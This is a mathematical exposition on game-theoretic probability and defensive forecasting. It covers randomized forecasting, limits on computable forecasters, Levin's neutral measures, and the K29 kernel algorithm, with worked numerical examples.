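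Even with a secret draw, Forecaster cannot keep $\delta$ fixed, because Skeptic's small expected gains compound. Suppose $\delta = 0.01$ and Skeptic sets his stake to about 2% of his capital, which is close to the best proportion. A win multiplies his capital by about 1.0101 and a loss by about 0.9901, so one of each multiplies it by 1.0001. Since he wins about half the time, he will eventually multiply his capital by 1,000, though this takes about 138,000 rounds. Halving $\delta$ makes it take about four times as long.

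Vovk and Shafer therefore make Forecaster more precise from round to round, as in the bisection search. He chooses a small limit $\varepsilon$ for Skeptic's total expected gain and keeps the expected gain on round $n$ below $\varepsilon/2^n$. If Skeptic's stake stays at one ticket and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the distance between the two points is 0.01 on the first round and halves on each later round. By round 50 it is less than $2 \times 10^{-17}$, which is smaller than the gap between adjacent standard double-precision numbers near 0.5.

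V'yugin (2008) proves in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* that Forecaster cannot avoid this growing need for precision. His theorem covers any forecaster whose possible forecasts on a round stay at least some fixed distance $\Delta$ apart in the long run, typically one who always rounds to a multiple of 0.01. He calls $\Delta$ the level of discreteness.

Reality's strategy in the theorem uses the probabilities of the draw, not its result. She chooses 0 if Forecaster is more likely than not to announce a number above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. Skeptic bets on zeros when the announced number is above 0.5 and on ones when it is not. Let $p^+$ be the lowest possible forecast above 0.5 and $p^-$ the highest one that is not above it. When Reality chooses 0, Forecaster lands above 0.5 at least half the time, and Skeptic then gains at least $p^+$ per ticket. He loses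 at most $p^-$ the rest of the time. His expected gain is therefore at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p^+ - p^-) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta.$$

The same bound holds when she chooses 1. The coin toss between 0.495 and 0.505 gives exactly this value, so no other way of drawing from a grid with that spacing would do better in the worst case.

To turn an expected gain into an actual one, V'yugin changes the rules slightly. Skeptic starts with 2 and puts half of it into a second account, which he uses to bet that the random number generator is not drawing from the distribution Forecaster announced. If the draws are fair, the average gain in the first account approaches its expected value and Skeptic gets rich there; otherwise he gets rich in the second. One can object that Skeptic needs this extra power to win, since only Forecaster may bet against the generator in Vovk and Shafer's game. V'yugin also derives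 a limit on calibration. Reality can choose the outcomes so that, either for the forecasts above 0.5 or for the rest, the sum of outcomes minus forecasts, divided by the number of rounds played, has an absolute value of about $\Delta/4$ or more infinitely often. For a forecaster who rounds to hundredths, $\Delta/4$ is 0.0025.

### From Foster and Vohra to the smearing proof

Randomized forecasting predates the continuous theorem of 2005. As V'yugin recounts, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be almost certain of calibration on any sequence of outcomes. Their result held only in the limit of an infinite sequence. Other researchers then extended it to calibration on subsequences picked out by a fixed rule. These results covered only calibration, whereas Ville had shown that a bettor can also detect other failures, such as frequencies that converge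 more slowly than the law of the iterated logarithm permits.

In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni extended the idea to arbitrary tests. We fix in advance the number of rounds and a test that accepts or rejects the forecaster based on all the forecasts and outcomes. The only condition is that, whatever probability distribution the outcomes come from, a forecaster who announces its true probabilities must pass with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the outcomes can then also pass with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ by randomising, however the outcomes turn out. This forecaster has to know the test, and preparing for it may take a great deal of computation.

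Vovk and Shafer's theorem applies to any betting strategy whose stakes on each round are bounded, continuous or not. It appeared in a journal in 2005, but the list of the Rutgers–Royal Holloway group's *Working Papers* dates the first version to June 2003, fifteen months before the first version of the continuous theorem.

The proof works one round at a time. If Reality chose 1 with probability $q$ and Forecaster knew $q$, he could announce it, and Skeptic's expected gain would be zero. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that Forecaster can do equally well without knowing $q$ if he draws his forecast from a suitable distribution. The theorem requires a finite number of moves, so Vovk and Shafer restrict Forecaster to a finite set of forecasts, dense enough to keep Skeptic's expected gain within the allowance of $\varepsilon/2^n$.

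They describe the luck of the draw as a game too. Forecaster bets against his own random number generator, at odds that are fair if it draws from the distribution he announced, and he never risks more than his starting capital of 1. If his capital is $F_n$ and Skeptic's is $K_n$, Forecaster can guarantee

$$K_n \le (1+\varepsilon)F_n$$

on every round. Skeptic can then get rich only if Forecaster gets rich as well, which would discredit the generator. Sandroni's theorem follows, apart from some technicalities. Vovk and Shafer work backwards from the end of the test and convert it into a betting strategy that multiplies Skeptic's money by at least $1/\varepsilon$ whenever the test rejects the forecasts. Forecaster plays against that strategy. By Ville's inequality, his own capital reaches $1/\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$ if the generator is fair, so the test rejects him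 no more often than that.

This guarantee holds formally even if Reality sees the draw, but it means much less. In the coin-toss example, Reality would choose the outcomes to suit the draws, and Forecaster's bets against the generator would earn him 0.5 on every round. Under the rules, this would discredit a generator that was working perfectly. Vovk and Shafer therefore have to assume that Reality is not malicious in this way.

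Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, showed that the randomized theorem follows from the continuous one. The idea is to smear Skeptic's bets:

1. Choose a set of points close together in the space of forecasts. Give each point a weight at every forecast $p$. The weights add up to 1, change continuously with $p$, and are positive only for points near $p$.
2. Replace Skeptic's gain at $p$ by the weighted average of his gains at the nearby points. The new function is continuous in $p$ even if the old one was not.
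3. The averaging may leave Skeptic with a small expected profit. Subtract a fee to cover it, and apply the continuous theorem. This gives a forecast $p^*$ at which the smeared gain is no more than the fee, whatever the outcome.
4. Do not announce $p^*$. Draw one of the nearby points instead, using the weights at $p^*$ as probabilities.

Skeptic's expected gain against this draw equals the smeared gain at $p^*$, so it is also no more than the fee. For the jump at 0.5, we can use the points 0.495 and 0.505, with the weight shifting steadily from one to the other as $p$ moves between them. Smearing turns the jump into a ramp. The forecast $p^*$ is 0.5, where the two weights are equal, so Forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between the two points. The fee is 0.005, the same as the expected gain in the table.

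Vovk's proof also shows that Forecaster needs little randomness. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, he needs to randomise over no more points than there are outcomes, and the points can be as close together as he likes. For yes-or-no events, two neighbouring points are enough against every discontinuous strategy that the theorem covers. Kakade and Foster had already noticed that some calibration results need very little randomisation.

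### Is continuity a reasonable condition?

The most principled defence of the condition comes from L. E. J. Brouwer, the mathematician who founded intuitionism, who held that computable functions are always continuous. Suppose a program receives the forecast digit by digit and has to work out Skeptic's stake. If the digits begin 0.4999…, a later digit may show that the number is below 0.5, but if the nines continue forever, the number is exactly 0.5. The program must choose a stake after reading finitely many digits, and those digits are compatible with forecasts on both sides of the threshold. It therefore cannot compute a stake that jumps from +1 to −1 at 0.5. Vovk and Shafer conclude that a strategy that must distinguish forecasts below 0.25 from the rest is reasonable mathematically but not computationally. Shafer calls this a philosophical argument, and adds that little is lost by dropping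 the condition if Forecaster can randomise out of Reality's sight. The theory of logical induction relies on a similar restriction, since its traders must respond continuously to prices.

This defence applies to real numbers with infinitely many digits, but actual forecasts have a few decimal places, or at most the 53 binary digits of a double-precision number. A program can compare such a number with 0.5 in a single instruction. Because there are only finitely many possible forecasts, a program could even look up a separate stake for each one in a table, so every strategy on them is computable, whether or not it is continuous.

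Rounding also weakens the theorem for continuous strategies, because the root may lie between two permitted forecasts. If Skeptic stakes $1 - 3p$, the root is 1/3, and a forecaster limited to two decimals will announce 0.33. The stake there is 0.01, and Skeptic gains 0.0067 if the event happens. A finer grid makes this loss smaller, but it does not help against a jump, where Skeptic, with Reality's help, still gains at least 0.5 per round.

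Vovk and colleagues also argue that an observer who can measure the forecasts only with finite precision will never notice what is wrong with the forecasts that converge to 0.5. This is true of the example, but it depends on where Reality puts her threshold. Suppose the observer rounds to two decimals and Reality moves her threshold from 0.5 to 0.495, where the rounded value jumps from 0.49 to 0.50. The defensive forecasts now converge to 0.495 from both sides. The observer reads 0.49 before each outcome of 1 and 0.50 before each outcome of 0, so he can see that the forecasts are badly calibrated. The argument works better for an observer whose instrument makes small random errors. A forecast just below the threshold will then often look as though it were just above, so his average stake changes gradually as the forecast moves, and Forecaster can bring it to zero.

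A third defence is that the tests people care about are already continuous. Vovk and colleagues conjecture that any natural law of probability can be turned into a continuous betting strategy. They offer no proof, and the conjecture seems hard to prove without a definition of "natural". Their evidence consists of examples. The strategies in Shafer and Vovk's 2001 book cover the law of large numbers, the law of the iterated logarithm and the central limit theorem, and Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes all of them as continuous or easy to make continuous.

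The standard check of calibration is an awkward case for the conjecture. It sorts forecasts into bins, such as 0 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.5, and compares the frequency of ones in each bin with the forecasts there. Vovk and Shafer turn this into a strategy by dividing Skeptic's money among four bettors, one for each quarter of the interval, who bet only when the forecast falls in their own bin. Reality can make this Skeptic infinitely rich with the rule of Dawid and Oakes, since 0.5 is the edge of a bin. We can repair the test by giving the bins soft edges, so that a forecast of 0.499 counts partly towards each of the two middle bins. The soft bins can be as close to the sharp ones as we like. This change seems to matter little for judging a weather forecaster, because the choice of 0.5 as an edge has no meteorological basis.

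The restriction to continuous strategies matters more if the outcomes can depend on the forecast. The counterexample requires Reality to respond to differences in the forecast as small as the ones Skeptic bets on. The weather does not do this, but an opponent who reads the forecast before acting can. If Forecaster can keep his number secret until the outcome is settled, he can protect himself against the jump at 0.5 by tossing a coin to choose between 0.5 and the largest double-precision number below it, which is about $5.6 \times 10^{-17}$ away. V'yugin's theorem implies that Skeptic still has an edge, but he would need more than $10^{33}$ rounds to multiply his money by 1,000. If Forecaster has to publish his number first, he cannot stop a Skeptic with a sharp threshold from getting rich with Reality's help.

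## Can one forecaster defeat every computable test?

So far, Forecaster has known Skeptic's strategy. Suppose instead he knows only that it is continuous and computable, meaning that some program can calculate it to any required precision. Could a single forecasting program be safe against all such strategies?

No computable forecaster defeats every computable test. Vovk notes in *Predictions as statements and decisions* that for every computable continuous test there is a computable forecaster who defeats it, but this allows a different forecaster for each test.

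### Defeating one program

In the proof of the continuous theorem, Forecaster looks for a root of Skeptic's stake function. But there may be no way to calculate an exact root, even if a program can calculate the function.

Suppose the stake falls from 1 at a forecast of 0 to a tiny number $h$ at 1/3, stays at $h$ until 2/3, and then falls to −1 at 1. The only root lies above 2/3 if $h$ is positive and below 1/3 if $h$ is negative. Skeptic can tie $h$ to an unsolved problem, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He checks 4, 6, 8 and so on. If the $k$th number he checks is the first counterexample, $h$ is $2^{-k}$ for even $k$ and $-2^{-k}$ for odd $k$. If there is no counterexample, $h$ is zero.

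A program can calculate $h$ as precisely as we like. Checking twenty numbers without finding a counterexample is enough to show that $h$ is within a millionth of zero. But every exact root is in the range from 1/3 to 2/3 if the conjecture is true, and outside it if the conjecture is false. Forecaster would therefore have to settle the conjecture before he could choose a forecast he knew to be an exact root.

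If he announces 0.5 instead, Skeptic gains less than a millionth. To do this in general, Forecaster chooses the total gain $\varepsilon$ that he is willing to allow over the whole game, and on round $n$ he sets a tolerance of $\delta = \varepsilon/2^n$. He then searches as follows:

1. Calculate $S_n(1)$ to within $\delta/4$. If the result is at least $-3\delta/4$, announce 1.
2. Otherwise, calculate $S_n(0)$ to within $\delta/4$. If the result is at most $3\delta/4$, announce 0.
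3. Otherwise, $S_n$ is certainly positive at 0 and negative at 1. Calculate it at the midpoint to within $\delta/4$. If the result lies between $-3\delta/4$ and $3\delta/4$, announce the midpoint. If not, the sign there is certain, so keep the half that contains a root and repeat this step.

Forecaster compares only his own approximations, which are fractions, with fixed limits, so he never has to decide whether a number is exactly zero. The search always ends, because the intervals close in on a root and a continuous function is close to zero near its roots. Whichever number he announces, Skeptic gains at most $\delta$ on that round. The tolerances $\varepsilon/2, \varepsilon/4, \varepsilon/8, \ldots$ add up to $\varepsilon$, so Skeptic's capital never exceeds $1+\varepsilon$.

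The search is the same for every strategy, so one program could defeat any computable continuous test if it had the test's code before the game.

### Mixing infinitely many tests

Forecaster can also prepare for many tests at once, by playing against a Skeptic who divides his money among them. Suppose the tests form an infinite list, and test $k$ receives $2^{-k}$ of the starting capital. The shares 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Let $K_n^{(k)}$ be the capital that test $k$ would have after $n$ rounds if it had started with 1. Forecaster keeps the total below his limit:

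$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} 2^{-k} K_n^{(k)} \le 1+\varepsilon.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the limit either. Hence

$$K_n^{(k)} \le (1+\varepsilon)\,2^k,$$

and Forecaster defeats every test on the list.

This bound soon becomes very weak. The first test can at most roughly double its money, but the tenth can multiply its money by about 1,000, which we would normally treat as conclusive evidence against the forecasts. The bound allows test 30 to multiply its money by a billion.

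Forecaster can improve on this with weights that shrink more slowly, such as $1/(k(k+1))$. These also add up to 1, and they limit test 30 to a factor of about 930 and test 1,000 to a factor of about a million. But he cannot protect himself equally well against every test, because among any $N$ tests, at least one has a weight of $1/N$ or less, so its bound is at least $N$.

Every forecasting rule has this weakness. There are 1,024 possible sequences of ten binary outcomes. Suppose each sequence has its own bettor, who puts all his money on it. Any rule Forecaster uses gives at least one sequence a probability of 1/1,024 or less. If Reality chooses that sequence, its bettor multiplies his money by at least 1,024. So a forecaster who defeats an infinite list of tests limits how much each bettor can multiply his money, but some of those limits must be high.

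Forecaster needs to add up only finitely many stakes on each round, because no test may bet more than it has. If he keeps his first forecast between 0.01 and 0.99, no bettor can multiply his money by more than 100 on that round. The tests from number 31 onwards start with a total of $2^{-30}$, so together they can gain less than a ten-millionth, and he can ignore them. Keeping away from 0 and 1 also adds little to what bettors can gain, because a bettor who spends everything on tickets at 0.99 gains only about 1% if he wins. On later rounds Forecaster moves his limits closer to 0 and 1 and consults more tests, so that the errors stay within his tolerances.

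### Which tests can a program list?

The mixture works only if a program can generate the list and every entry on it outputs a stake on every round. If Forecaster waits for a program that never finishes, he never announces a forecast.

We can meet both requirements by imposing time limits. We list all programs and pair each one with every limit of the form $c\,n^c$ steps on round $n$, for $c = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$. If a program has not produced a stake when its time runs out, we set its stake to zero. Every polynomial-time strategy runs within one of these limits, so it appears on the list, and every entry has a stake by its time limit.

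Two more rules turn the entries into continuous tests. First, each program must output a graph made of connected straight segments, which is always continuous. *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* (2011) builds its tests from pieces of this kind. Second, if a program's bet is more than it can afford, we reduce the bet to the most it can afford. The "trading firm" in the theory of logical induction is a similar mixture of all polynomial-time traders.

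Without time limits, the list would have to include every program that always finishes and leave out the rest. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell in general whether another program will finish. If Forecaster gave each program a fixed time and ignored those that were late, he would never take the bets of some computable strategies into account, because for any limit he can calculate, some strategies need longer on every round.

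### A test that the forecaster has missed

No cleverer way of compiling the list would help, because every forecasting program loses to some computable test. Suppose Skeptic and Reality both have a copy of Forecaster's program. On each round, they do the following:

1. Both run the program on the past outcomes and calculate the coming forecast to within 0.1. Call the result $q$.
2. If $q$ is below 0.5, Skeptic buys a number of tickets equal to half his capital. Otherwise, he sells the same number.
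3. Reality chooses 1 if $q$ is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

If $q$ is below 0.5, the real forecast is below 0.6 and the event happens, so Skeptic gains more than 0.4 on each ticket he buys. If $q$ is 0.5 or more, the forecast is at least 0.4 and the event does not happen, so he gains at least 0.4 on each ticket he sells. Since he trades half as many tickets as he has units of capital, his capital grows by a factor of at least 1.2 on every round. It passes 1,000 within 38 rounds and 82 million within 100. He never risks bankruptcy, because he can lose at most half his capital on a round.

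They use an approximation, $q$, because a program cannot always tell whether a forecast that begins 0.4999… is below 0.5. Because $q$ is a fraction, the program can always compare it with 0.5.

Reality plays much as she does in the example of Dawid and Oakes, but Skeptic no longer needs a stake that jumps at a forecast of 0.5. He fixes his stake before Forecaster announces a number, so the stake is a constant function of the forecast. Constant functions are continuous, so requiring continuity does not protect Forecaster.

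If Forecaster knew this strategy, he could defeat it by announcing 1 whenever Skeptic was about to buy and 0 whenever Skeptic was about to sell. But he would then be running a different program, and we could construct a new Skeptic and a new sequence of outcomes against that program.

Reality does not have to be malicious either. If there is no background information, the outcomes depend only on Forecaster's program, so someone could compute them before the game begins, and another forecaster could predict them perfectly.

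This also proves that no program can list all the computable continuous tests. If one could, Forecaster could defeat them all by mixing them. But the Skeptic we have just constructed is computable and continuous, so he would be on the list, and he gets infinitely rich against Forecaster. Similarly, a forecaster who defeats every polynomial-time strategy cannot himself run in polynomial time, since the Skeptic who copies him needs only slightly more time.

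Randomising does not help Forecaster. Suppose he draws his forecast at random, with probabilities that his program calculates. Skeptic and Reality cannot see the number he draws, but they can calculate its average to within 0.1 and use this estimate as $q$. Skeptic's stake does not depend on the number drawn, so he can expect to gain at least 20% of his capital, just as he would against a forecaster who announced the average.

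Skeptic also never loses a bet, because Reality always chooses the outcome he has backed. Forecaster does best by announcing certainty every time, with the forecast right 60% of the time and wrong 40%. Even then, Skeptic breaks even when the forecast is right and gains half his capital when it is wrong, so in the long run his capital grows by more than 17% a round. Secrecy no longer protects Forecaster, because Skeptic now needs to know only the average forecast, not which side of 0.5 the actual number falls on.

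### Levin's neutral measure

A single forecaster can pass every computable test, and many others, if its forecasts don't have to come from a program. This follows from applying Levin's theorem of the 1970s to a test that includes all of them.

The tests in Levin's theory judge a whole infinite sequence $\omega$ at once. A *uniform test* gives a score $t(\omega, P)$ to each sequence $\omega$ and probability distribution $P$, and a high score counts against $P$. It must satisfy two conditions:

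- For every $P$, the average score is at most 1 when $P$ generates the sequence.
- A program can approximate the score from below, given better and better approximations to $\omega$ and $P$.

The score is like the final capital of a Skeptic who began with 1. If $P$ is right, the probability of a score of $C$ or more is at most $1/C$.

In *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, Gács proves that there is a universal uniform test, whose score is at least a fixed fraction of the score on any other uniform test, though the fraction can differ from test to test. The universal test is again a weighted sum over a list of programs. Some of these programs calculate functions whose average is too high. The 2011 paper on classes of measures handles this by "trimming" each function, which means following its approximations as they grow and adding no more to them once the average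 would otherwise pass 2. Trimming doesn't change functions whose average is within the allowed limit.

This list can be complete because the test counts whatever each program has contributed so far without waiting for more, even if the program has stalled. With computable betting strategies, a stalled program would have stopped Forecaster altogether.

A probability distribution $M$ is *neutral* if the universal score is at most 1 for every sequence. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) says that "no experimental outcome" could then refute the hypothesis that $M$ is the true distribution.

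To see why neutral distributions exist, consider a single yes-or-no event. A forecast $p$ gives a score $t(1,p)$ if the event happens and $t(0,p)$ if it does not. The first condition becomes

$$p\,t(1,p) + (1-p)\,t(0,p) \le 1,$$

so at each forecast at least one of the two scores is at most 1. Colour a forecast red if $t(1,p) \le 1$ and blue if $t(0,p) \le 1$, allowing it to have both colours. Every forecast then has a colour. The forecast 1 is red, because the average there is just $t(1,1)$, and the forecast 0 is blue. The second condition implies that each coloured set contains its own boundary points. As we go from 0 to 1, blue must meet red somewhere, and the forecast where they meet has both colours. Neither outcome can refute it.

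With three or more outcomes, the interval becomes a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and there is one colour for each outcome. Gács uses Sperner's lemma, a combinatorial result that also implies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, to find a point that has all the colours. He then uses compactness to extend the result to infinitely many outcomes. If every finite collection of these closed sets has a point in common, then there is a point common to all of them.

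The last step fails if the outcome can be any whole number. However Forecaster spreads his probability over the whole numbers, less than 1/1,024 of it lies beyond some point. Gács constructs a test that gives a score of at least 10 to every number beyond such a point, with scores that rise without limit further out. No distribution can therefore be neutral, whether or not a program can compute it. Adding a single outcome called "infinity" makes the space compact again, so a neutral distribution exists. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* makes a similar argument against neutral distributions for infinite sequences of whole numbers, but sequences of zeros and ones do not have this problem.

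A neutral distribution over binary sequences must give positive probability to every computable sequence, such as the sequence of all 1s. A fair coin gives this sequence probability zero, and a test that checks for it will refute the fair coin if it occurs. If $M$ gives it probability $c > 0$, the product of the forecasts along the sequence never falls below $c$, so the forecasts must approach 1. A forecaster who uses $M$ likewise learns to predict each sequence we constructed against computable forecasters, since those sequences are also computable.

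A weaker question is whether each sequence is random under some distribution of its own. The answer is trivially yes if the distribution may give that sequence a probability of 1. *Measures and their random reals* (2008) proves that every non-computable sequence is random under some distribution that gives the sequence itself a probability of zero. But each sequence may need a different distribution, whereas $M$ works for all sequences at once.

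A neutral measure would be awkward to use in the forecasting game even if we had one. Vovk points out that it would have to assign probabilities to the background information as well as the outcomes. In the game, Reality can announce any background information, and Forecaster does not need to give it a probability.

### Why no program can compute it

For binary sequences, we can reuse the argument with Skeptic's copy of the program. If a program could compute $M$, it could also compute the forecasts that follow from $M$, and Skeptic would get infinitely rich on some sequence. The universal test would give that sequence an infinite score, so $M$ would not be neutral.

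Gács proves the stronger result that, for the whole numbers together with infinity, no program can approximate the probabilities of a neutral measure even from one side, above or below.

Suppose a program could approximate the measure's probabilities from above. For each $n$, it could search for a number $y_n$ whose probability is certainly below $2^{-n}$. Such numbers exist because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Skeptic bets a share $1/(n(n+1))$ of his money on each $y_n$. If the outcome is $y_{30}$, his share of 1/930 grows by a factor of more than a billion, leaving him with over 1.1 million times his starting money. With larger $n$ he can win as much as he likes, so some outcomes refute the measure. These outcomes are improbable under the measure, but a short program can compute them in advance.

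If the program approximates the probabilities from below, an improbable number is harder to find, because any estimate might still rise. Gács solves this by using the total probability of the first $2^n$ numbers. The program waits until its estimates for these numbers add up to within $2 \times 2^{-n}$ of the total, then picks a number whose estimate is below $2 \times 2^{-n}$. There must be one, since $2^n$ numbers cannot all have that much probability. Even if the whole remainder went to this number, its probability would stay below $4 \times 2^{-n}$, which is small enough for the same kind of bet. The program does not have the total in advance, but a uniform test receives the measure as an input and can check whether a guess at the total is close enough.

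Levin's original definition put extra conditions on the tests. With fewer tests to satisfy, he could find a neutral *semimeasure* that a program can approximate from below. A semimeasure is like a probability distribution except that its probabilities may add up to less than 1. Vovk considers this only a partial remedy for the lack of computability. Gács says his own definition is not necessarily final, and that someone may yet find a good argument for conditions like Levin's.

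A uniform test receives $M$ as an input, but it can't calculate each forecast to within 0.1 and bet against it as before, because it must give the same score however we write $M$ down. If a forecast is 0.5, one approximation of $M$ may give 0.49 and another 0.51, so the outcome Skeptic bets on and the sequence he expects would depend on which approximation he used. A Skeptic who has one particular written version of $M$ can use this strategy, and with Reality's help he will get rich.

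The paper on neutral measures and randomness tests uses a version of this argument to show that a neutral measure $M$ has no least informative written form, meaning one that a program could recover from any other. If it had one, a test could use that form without gaining an unfair advantage and would find a sequence that refutes $M$, so $M$ would not be neutral. Any way of writing $M$ out in full therefore adds information that is not in the measure itself.

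### Computable and Martin-Löf randomness

These results have close counterparts in the theory of random sequences, which usually begins with a fixed forecast of 0.5 on every round. A sequence is *computably random* if no computable test makes its capital grow without bound on it. Per Martin-Löf introduced a stricter requirement in 1966, which allows Skeptic more strategies. A sequence is *Martin-Löf random* if, in addition, no test whose capital a program can only approximate from below makes its capital grow without bound on it.

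If we use the same definitions for other forecasts, a forecaster who defeats every computable test on every sequence of outcomes makes every sequence computably random relative to his forecasts. No program can do this. The neutral measure makes every sequence random in the stronger Martin-Löf sense, but no program can compute it.

There is a universal Martin-Löf test, as *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* (2022) records, but there is no universal computable test. When a computable test bets against forecasts of 0.5, Reality can choose an outcome on each round on which the test does not gain, apart from small errors whose total stays below a fixed limit. A program can compute the resulting sequence, so a second computable test can bet correctly on every round and get infinitely rich on a sequence that the first test misses.

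A universal Martin-Löf test would leave Forecaster only one opponent to defeat, but he cannot calculate the stake he has to bring to zero. He can only approximate this opponent's capital from below, and he can never be sure that the approximation has stopped growing.

Forecaster could defeat every computable continuous test if he had an oracle, an imaginary device that identifies which programs always finish. He could use it to list all these tests and then mix them. But a Skeptic with the same oracle could still calculate Forecaster's forecasts in advance and, with Reality's help, multiply his own capital by 1.2 on every round.

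## How good are the forecasts?

Forecaster can defeat a weak test with useless forecasts. For example, he can defeat the test for overall bias by using the last outcome as his next forecast. Vovk notes in *Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* that if the first forecast is 0.5, the errors then sum to exactly 1/2 or −1/2 after every round, a better result than any honest forecaster could expect.

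Perdomo and Recht give a more extreme example. Suppose Forecaster has to announce a temperature each evening, and the next day's temperature should stay at or below it 90% of the time. Statisticians call such a number a quantile. If his success rate so far is 90% or less, he announces 60°C, which is sure to succeed. Otherwise he announces −60°C, which is sure to fail. Without using any temperature data, he soon settles into a pattern of nine high forecasts to every low one, and after $T$ days his success rate is within $1/T$ of the target.

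Perdomo and Recht rule out this trick by requiring the right success rate within separate groups of rounds, where a group may depend on the forecast itself. The temperature forecaster then fails, because his success rate is 100% on the days when he says 60°C and 0% on the others.

### The K29 algorithm

For yes-or-no events, Vovk and colleagues obtain better forecasts by combining tests of calibration at every level between 0 and 1. Each test uses a bell-shaped function $I_j(p)$ of width $\sigma$ that peaks at some level, say 0.3. Skeptic bets from two accounts, staking a fraction $\varepsilon I_j(p)$ of the first account's capital on ones and the same fraction of the second's on zeros, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Both bets are negligible unless the forecast $p$ is close to 0.3, so together they test whether ones occur about 30% of the time on those rounds.

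Let $A_j$ be the sum of the past errors, each weighted by the height of the bell at the forecast made on that round:

$$A_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} I_j(p_i)(y_i - p_i).$$

Since $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the two accounts now hold about $1 + \varepsilon A_j$ and $1 - \varepsilon A_j$. Their combined stake is therefore

$$\varepsilon I_j(p)(1+\varepsilon A_j) - \varepsilon I_j(p)(1-\varepsilon A_j) = 2\varepsilon^2 I_j(p) A_j.$$

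Now place bells densely along the whole interval and add up their stakes. The factor $2\varepsilon^2$ does not affect where the total is zero, so we can drop it. This leaves

$$S_n(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} K(p,p_i)(y_i-p_i), \qquad K(p,p') = \sum_j I_j(p)I_j(p').$$

The function $K$ is a *kernel*, a measure of how similar two forecasts are. For these bells it is roughly proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p-p')^2}{4\sigma^2}\right),$$

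which is 1 when the forecasts are equal and almost 0 when they are many widths apart. Forecaster therefore looks for a $p$ at which his past errors cancel, giving most weight to the rounds on which he said something close to $p$. Vovk and colleagues call this the K29 algorithm, after the proof of the weak law of large numbers that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1929.

We can run the first few rounds by hand with $\sigma = 0.1$, so that the kernel is $\exp(-(p-p')^2/0.04)$.

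1. There are no past errors, so any forecast will do. Forecaster says 0.5, and the outcome is 1. His error is 0.5.
2. The stake function is $0.5\exp(-(p-0.5)^2/0.04)$, which is positive everywhere. Forecaster says 1, and the outcome is 0. His error is −1.
3. The stake is now zero where $0.5\exp(-(p-0.5)^2/0.04) = \exp(-(p-1)^2/0.04)$. Taking logarithms gives $p = 0.75 + 0.04\ln 0.5 \approx 0.72$.

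The next forecast rises to about 0.79 if the third outcome is a one and falls to about 0.58 if it is a zero.

The jump to certainty after a single observation matters less over a long run. In their 2005 experiment, Vovk and colleagues ran K29 with $\sigma = 0.01$ on 1,000 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. They compared it with Laplace's rule, which forecasts $(k+1)/(n+1)$ on round $n$, where $k$ is the number of ones so far. The two sets of forecasts were almost indistinguishable.

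They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. K29's forecast fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. It rose again when the ones began, but hesitated around 0.5, "as if expecting the process to reverse to the original probability". Laplace's rule reacts much more slowly because it gives every past outcome the same weight. If half of the random bits were ones, it would forecast 0.25 after the zeros and only 0.5 after the ones. With $\sigma = 0.01$, K29 almost ignores errors made at forecasts more than 0.05 away from its current one, so the first 1,000 rounds have little effect on it once it has left the region around 0.5.

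This contest is fairly easy to win because Laplace's rule assumes that the probability never changes. Any method that gives less weight to old data would also have beaten it on the second sequence. The experiment still shows that a forecaster who only tries to balance his past errors can produce sensible forecasts when his opponent tests calibration at every level.

### Why the errors stay small

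The guarantee for K29 comes from expanding a square. Describe each round by a list of features $\Phi(p,x)$, where $p$ is the forecast and $x$ is the background information, and let $E_n$ be the sum of the errors so far, each multiplied by its features:

$$E_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\,\Phi(p_i,x_i).$$

Write $\Phi_n$ for the features of round $n$. Then

$$\|E_n\|^2 = \|E_{n-1}\|^2 + 2(y_n-p_n)\,\Phi_n\cdot E_{n-1} + (y_n-p_n)^2\|\Phi_n\|^2.$$

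The middle term is twice what Skeptic gains on this round if he stakes $\Phi_n \cdot E_{n-1}$. If the features change continuously with the forecast, so does this stake, and Forecaster can choose $p_n$ so that Skeptic gains nothing whatever the outcome. He can therefore keep the cross term at or below zero on every round. Only the last terms add up, and if no feature list is longer than $M$, we get

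$$\|E_T\|^2 \le \sum_{n=1}^{T}(y_n-p_n)^2\|\Phi_n\|^2 \le M^2T.$$

The accumulated error is at most $M\sqrt{T}$, so the average error shrinks at least as fast as $M/\sqrt{T}$. Kolmogorov's proof has the same cross terms, but they are zero on average there because the random quantities are uncorrelated. Here Forecaster controls them through his choice of forecast, and the outcomes need not be random.

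The stake depends on the features only through inner products, which a kernel can supply directly. Forecaster can then use infinitely many features without ever writing them down. Every kernel has a family of functions that goes with it, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. For each function $f$ in the family, K29 guarantees that

$$\left|\sum_{n=1}^{T}(y_n-p_n)f(p_n,x_n)\right| \le c\,\|f\|\sqrt{T},$$

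where $c^2$ is the largest value of $K(z,z)$, the similarity of a situation to itself. The norm $\|f\|$ measures the size of the function and, for the kernels of interest here, how steeply it rises and falls. Forecaster is thus playing against a whole family of tests at once, but he gives a weaker guarantee against the sharper ones.

Vovk also analyses a variant called K29*, which adds $K(z,z)(0.5-p)$ to the stake function, where $z$ is the current situation together with the forecast $p$. The extra term pulls the forecast towards 0.5 and halves the bound. It also makes the early forecasts less extreme, as repeating the calculation with $\sigma = 0.1$ shows.

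| Outcomes so far | K29 | K29* | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 1, 0 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.5 |

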